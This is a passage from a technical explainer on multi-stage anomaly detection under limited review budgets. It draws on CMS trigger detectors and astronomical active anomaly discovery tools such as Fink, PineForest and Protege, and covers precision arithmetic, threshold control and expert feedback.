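In the running example, the detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate raises alerts on 95 relevant novel cases and 49,995 other inputs. Suppose a large model then checks these alerts, keeps 90% of the relevant cases and wrongly passes 1% of the rest. That leaves about 86 relevant cases and 500 others:

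$$\text{precision} = \frac{85.5}{85.5 + 500} = 14.6\%$$

At ten seconds per alert, a reviewer needs about 1.6 hours a day to check the remaining alerts. Checking all the first-stage alerts would take 139 hours.

Each stage multiplies the odds that an alert is relevant by that stage's likelihood ratio. The ratios here are 19 and 90, so together they raise the odds by a factor of 1,710, from 1:9,999 to about 1:6.

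The lightweight filter improves precision as well as saving computing time. Without it, the large model would have to run 20 times as many checks, and would pass 90 relevant cases and 9,999 others, a precision of 0.9%. With the filter, the system passes only four or five fewer relevant cases a day.

The recalls of successive stages also multiply, as in the chain of filters described earlier. A third stage with 90% recall would leave only 77% of the relevant cases. Early stages therefore need loose thresholds, and the relevant cases they lose can be found only by auditing the discarded inputs.

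### Errors that the stages share

The likelihood ratios multiply only if the two stages make unrelated errors. With a 1% false-positive rate, the large model would wrongly flag 9,999 irrelevant inputs if it checked the whole stream. If the errors are unrelated, the first-stage filter also wrongly flags 5% of these, which gives the 500 false alerts above. But both stages might easily flag the same irrelevant photograph because of a strange reflection.

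| Share of the 9,999 inputs that also fool the filter | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (unrelated errors) | 500 | 14.6% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 4.1% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.8% |

With complete overlap, the large model passes 20% of the irrelevant alerts it receives, although it would pass only 1% of random irrelevant inputs. A team should therefore test the second stage on alerts from the first stage, not on a random sample of the stream.

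Fewer relevant cases are lost when the filter and the large model miss the same ones. If the five relevant cases that the filter drops are among the ten that the large model would have dropped, 90 survive instead of 86.

Giving the stages different information should reduce the overlap, but isn't guaranteed to. The first filter of the CMS experiment runs two anomaly detectors in parallel. AXOL1TL scores a list of reconstructed objects, such as muons and jets, while CICADA scores raw energy deposits. Even so, *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) reports that both tend to give higher scores to events with many objects.

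### Setting the threshold from the review budget

If the next stage can examine B of every N inputs, the threshold is the score that a fraction B/N of recent inputs exceed. In the running example, a budget of 500 alerts a day makes that fraction 0.05%. The calculation needs no labels or examples of novelty.

CMS sets its thresholds so that the events with the highest scores get the most processing. About 100,000 events a second pass the first filter. A computer farm then reconstructs them in more detail and keeps about 1,000 a second. CMS tested AXOL1TL at five thresholds. Gandrakota explains that CMS stores events above the middle threshold in a reduced form and fully reconstructs those above the strictest one.

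Quinnan (2025), in *Anomaly Detection in the CMS L1 Trigger with AXOL1TL*, lists target rates of 1,000, 400, 200, 100 and 10 events a second, from the loosest threshold to the strictest. The total rates are higher. A plot by the CMS Collaboration gives about 3,800 at the loosest threshold, 1,500 at the middle one and 450 at the strictest. The targets probably count only events that no other part of the filter selects, which would fit the CMS Collaboration's totals for 2024:

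| Threshold | Events recorded | Selected by nothing else | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4.22 billion | 738 million | 17.5% |
| Tight | 2.62 billion | 318 million | 12.2% |
| Very tight | 0.95 billion | 48 million | 5.0% |

At stricter thresholds, a smaller share of the selected events were ones that CMS would otherwise have lost. This is probably because AXOL1TL tends to select busy, energetic events, which the ordinary selection rules usually catch too. When several detectors share a budget, the useful measure of each is how many alerts it adds to those the others already raise.

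CMS also compares versions of AXOL1TL at the same total rate. The fifth version, introduced in 2025, uses the reconstruction error as its score instead of a quantity from inside the network. For most simulated signals, it detects a larger share of events than the fourth version, according to *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026).

A threshold that fits the budget in the morning may not fit it by evening. Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC*, simulated a collider run with a threshold that accepted one event in 400 at the start. As the beams weakened, fewer collisions overlapped in each event and the scores fell. The filter then accepted too few events, left part of its capacity unused and missed more signals. Their remedy is a controller that changes the threshold after every batch by

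$$\Delta u = K_p\, e_t + K_d\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

where e_t is the difference between the measured rate and the target in batch t, and the constants K_p and K_d set how strongly the controller reacts. It kept the rate near the target and recorded up to about 70% more signal events than the fixed threshold. Much of that gain must come from using capacity that the fixed threshold wasted.

According to the CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026), rate-controlled thresholds make it practical to run the detectors live, even though changes in the beam or the equipment can shift the scores. The detectors still need monitoring and periodic retraining.

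A budget limits the amount of review work but doesn't change how items are ranked. In the earlier example, faulty images from the camera would take up all 500 of the day's alerts. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the ranking is wrong.

### Active anomaly discovery

Reviewers' judgements can correct the ranking. Online error control also uses such judgements, mainly to recover part of its error allowance, whereas active anomaly discovery uses them to change the scores. The algorithm dates from 2016 and starts from an isolation forest, a collection of random decision trees. Semenikhin, Kornilov and colleagues (2024), in *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection*, describe a version with 100 trees:

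1. **Build the trees.** Each tree takes 256 random objects and splits them at random, up to eight times along any branch. An unusual object tends to end up alone after only a few splits.
2. **Rank the objects.** An ordinary isolation forest gives higher scores to objects that need fewer splits on average. Active anomaly discovery gives every leaf (the end of a branch) a weight and adds up the weights of the leaves in which an object lands.
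3. **Ask the expert.** The expert sees the highest-ranked object and labels it as an anomaly or as nominal, meaning not of interest.
4. **Change the weights.** The algorithm adjusts them to fit the labels collected so far.
5. **Rank again.** The new weights give every object a new score, and the process repeats until the review budget runs out.

The score is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i(x)$$

where w_i is the weight of leaf i, and z_i(x) is 1 if the object lands in that leaf and 0 otherwise. An object lands in one leaf of each tree, so it has 100 leaves in total. Suppose an expert rejects an image with a camera fault and the algorithm lowers the weights of its 100 leaves equally. An image that shares 60 of those leaves then loses 60% as much score as the rejected one, and an image that shares none keeps its score. A few rejections can therefore push down thousands of similar images.

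The algorithm learns what to ignore much faster than what to look for. At the first stage's precision of 0.19%, a reviewer who judges 100 alerts has an 83% chance of finding no relevant cases. After the second stage, 100 alerts contain about 15 relevant cases, so staged review also makes the feedback more informative.

In the SNAD project's first large test of the algorithm, astronomers looked for supernovae among about 26.5 million light curves, which record how an object's brightness changes over time. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues report that the astronomers inspected 2,100 objects and found 104 (about 5%) that looked like supernovae, 57 of them previously unreported.

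### Learning what interests the user

Astronomaly, a tool introduced in 2021, keeps the novelty score separate from the user's interests. It starts with a ranking from an isolation forest, and the user rates some of the objects from 0 to 5. A random forest learns to predict these ratings for the rest, and Astronomaly adjusts the predictions according to how close each object is to those already rated. Active anomaly discovery instead changes the weights inside the detector.

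*Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (Lochner, 2026) describes one success, a ring-shaped radio source unlike any seen before, whose physics is still unexplained. It also explains why later work moved further away from novelty detection. With hand-made features, most galaxies that volunteers had called odd lay at the edge of the data, where an outlier detector can find them. Features from a neural network grouped the odd galaxies together much better, but often placed them deep among the ordinary ones.

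Astronomaly's successor, Protege, works without a novelty score. It fits a Gaussian process, a model that predicts how interesting each object is and how uncertain that prediction is. It then shows the user objects with high predicted interest and some with high uncertainty.

The SNAD project's PineForest stays closer to the isolation forest. After each label, it checks how well every tree separates the labelled anomalies from the objects the user rejected, then replaces the worst trees with new random ones.

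### Real-or-artefact scores

Semenikhin and colleagues trained a classifier to help feedback remove image faults more quickly, using 1,646 artefacts and 1,665 real astronomical objects that SNAD's experts had labelled in earlier searches. The classifier had an AUROC of 94%, and they added its real-or-artefact score, between 0 and 1, to the 54 features describing each light curve.

They ran both algorithms on about 67 million light curves, with three random starts, and inspected the first 100 objects from each run. The table gives the number of artefacts without and with the extra score:

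| Algorithm | Start 1 | Start 2 | Start 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 11 / 10 | 48 / 34 | 22 / 14 |
| Active anomaly discovery | 27 / 3 | 59 / 21 | 12 / 15 |

On average, the score reduced artefacts from 33 to 13 per 100 for active anomaly discovery, and from 27 to 19 for the plain forest. Once the score was available, a few leaves contained almost only artefacts, and the feedback algorithm could lower their weights. The plain forest can't single out such leaves because it averages over all its trees.

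But without the extra score, feedback did worse than no feedback in two of the three starts. Results varied so much between starts that three runs give only a rough estimate of the benefit.

Using the score as a feature is safer than discarding everything below a cutoff, because the expert's labels determine how much the score counts. Semenikhin and colleagues also found that the classifier gave scores near 0.5 to objects unlike its training examples. That should make the classifier less likely to label a new kind of object an artefact, although they didn't test this on a new kind.

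### Fink's ten alerts a night

Fink is a service that processes alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility. Every night, its anomaly detector sends the ten highest-ranked objects to experts through Slack and Telegram. The survey detects hundreds of thousands of candidates a night, so the experts see only a tiny fraction of them. *Anomaly detection in Fink* (Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector's first year, which began in January 2023.

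The detector uses 26 features and a separate isolation forest for each of two colour bands. In that year it led to 33 supernova candidates, 30 of them previously unreported, and nine new dwarf novae, which are double stars with repeated outbursts. On its first night, it flagged a helium-rich double star that turned out to be the third reliably classified example of its type.

Ten alerts a night adds up to 3,650 a year, and the 42 supernova candidates and dwarf novae are equal to about 1% of that number. The share of distinct objects that were interesting was higher, because the same object can appear on several nights and the list contained interesting objects besides these 42.

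Of the 33 supernova candidates, 29 were found because of a flaw in the reference images. Fink works with images from which the survey's software has subtracted an older picture of the same patch of sky. For these 29, the older picture included the supernova, so later images showed a steady "missing" source after subtraction. By then the explosion had faded, and nobody could take a spectrum to confirm it. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues count these cases as both discoveries and contaminants.

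Known asteroids made up much of the early output. Fink now requires at least four measurements in a colour band, which removes most asteroids because they usually appear at a given position only once. The rule would also exclude a real event visible for only two or three measurements.

Fink collects feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions on Telegram. By January 2026, 31 volunteers had given 789 reactions in one band and 744 in the other. Retraining with active anomaly discovery removed most eclipsing binaries, common variable stars that everyone had rejected, from the top ranks. The feedback can therefore suppress an unwanted class, but the published results don't show whether it also led to more discoveries.

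### Three feedback methods compared

Sreejith and Nichol (2026), in *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks*, gave PineForest, Astronomaly and Protege the same budget of 100 labels. They looked for variable stars among 430,431 light curves and for merging or disturbed galaxies among 283,354 images from the Euclid space telescope. After the first 100 objects, they also inspected the next 100 in each ranking without giving any more feedback:

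| | PineForest | Astronomaly | Protege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable stars, first 100 | 78 | 38 | 83 |
| Those missing from catalogues | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| Artefacts, first 100 | 20 | 54 | 14 |
| Variable stars, next 100 | 56 | 3 | 86 |
| Disturbed galaxies, first 100 | 70 | 29 | 19 |
| Disturbed galaxies, next 100 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

Protege was best on the light curves and worst on the images. It found the most variable stars but the fewest new ones in the first 100 light curves. Over all 200 light curves, PineForest found 39 candidates missing from catalogues, compared with 15 for Protege and 12 for Astronomaly. A team that wants discoveries may therefore be poorly served by choosing a method for how well it recovers a known class.

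Part of PineForest's advantage over Astronomaly came from its starting ranking, which differed because the two used different isolation forest software. In a sample of 50 RR Lyrae stars, a type of pulsating star, the median starting rank was 57 for PineForest and 1,199 for Astronomaly. But Protege started from the same ranking as Astronomaly, so its better results on the light curves came from how it learned.

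These tests were easier than a search in a noise-dominated stream. Sreejith and Nichol deliberately chose a common kind of galaxy and had first removed 43,288 images, mostly artefacts. The results also come from single sessions, and Semenikhin and colleagues' runs show how much results can depend on the random start. The difference between 83 and 78 variable stars is probably too small to mean anything, but the difference between 70 and 19 galaxies is large.

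### When experts disagree

Feedback methods assume that the labels express one consistent interest, but Fink's volunteers didn't share one. Dwarf novae were the most common class both among the objects they marked as anomalous and among those they marked as nominal. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues note that most classes received mixed labels.

Opposite labels on similar objects push the same leaf weights in opposite directions. If the volunteers split evenly on dwarf novae, the pooled model learns almost nothing about them, even though each volunteer may have a clear preference.

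Fink's team plans a separate model for each expert. This would account for differences in what interests them but leave each model with few labels. The 1,533 reactions average about 49 per volunteer across both colour bands, half the number of labels that Sreejith and Nichol allowed each method. Experts are more likely to agree on what is a camera fault, so a shared model for rejecting artefacts, combined with personal models for everything else, might need fewer labels.

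Labels can also change when people take a second look, by which time a feedback method would already have learned from the first labels. In a larger search, Sreejith sorted unusual galaxies into types, and then Sreejith and Nichol inspected them again together. Of 35 possible gravitational lenses (galaxies that bend the light of more distant ones), they kept 25, reclassified five as ring galaxies and rejected five. Of 214 possible ring galaxies, they kept 197.

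### Early judgements and classes never shown

The expert labels only the top-ranked items, and those labels determine which items the expert sees next. A rare kind of item that resembles one the expert rejected early can therefore drop down the ranking before anyone sees it.

Sreejith and Nichol tested how much the starting labels matter by giving each method the 100 labels from another method's session. On the images, Protege found 30 disturbed galaxies with PineForest's labels but only 15 with Astronomaly's. They suggest that Protege benefits from a starting set with many positive examples. PineForest's set fits this explanation because it had 70 positives, but Protege found 22 disturbed galaxies with its own set, which had 19 positives, and only 15 with Astronomaly's, which had 29.

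More labels didn't always help. PineForest found between 54 and 62 disturbed galaxies with the extra labels, compared with 70 without them. Labels affected Protege's results on the light curves much less, and it found 80 to 88 variable stars whichever labels it received.

One remedy is to start with known examples of the target. Sreejith and Nichol gave each method 15 RR Lyrae stars and checked how many of the other 50 ranked in the top 100. That share rose from 4% to 96% for Protege and from 58% to 98% for PineForest, but only from 4% to 6% for Astronomaly. SNAD used the same approach to look for unusually bright supernovae, starting from eight confirmed ones. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues report that 120 inspections among about 14 million objects produced eight candidates, two of them new.

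Expert feedback on known examples contains no direct information about a kind of item that nobody has seen, so the method can rank such an item highly only if its novelty score is high or it resembles something the expert liked.

Random exploration gives every input some chance of review, but it is slow to find rare cases. If a team in the running example spends 50 of its 500 daily checks on random inputs, it will find a relevant novel case about once every 200 days. The same 50 checks would find an example of a kind that makes up 1% of the stream about once every two days. Random checks are therefore useful mainly for noticing common kinds that are ranked too low for review.

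More selective exploration may work better. Protege's uncertain objects come from parts of the data where the expert has given few labels, and PineForest's new random trees can isolate objects that the old trees missed. Sreejith and Nichol compared complete methods, so their results don't show how much these steps contribute.

They also combined the two methods in a search of 10,000 Euclid images. Protege chose the first 1,800 before the computer ran out of memory. PineForest then used the labels from those images to choose the other 8,200. The search found 799 unusual galaxies, including nine possible gravitational lenses that were missing from the published Euclid catalogues they checked. Without a random sample for comparison, it is hard to say how much the ranking or the switch of method helped.

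A team can also reserve some of its daily checks for a ranking that feedback never changes. If 50 of the 500 daily checks went to the original detector's highest scores, something new that resembled an early rejection could still be checked. Emami and colleagues propose a similar division for particle collisions, with a controller that keeps about 90% of the events from one important known process and can give the remaining capacity to anomaly detection. In a noisy stream, the reserved checks would need their own noise filter, because the original ranking would otherwise fill them with the same faulty images every day.
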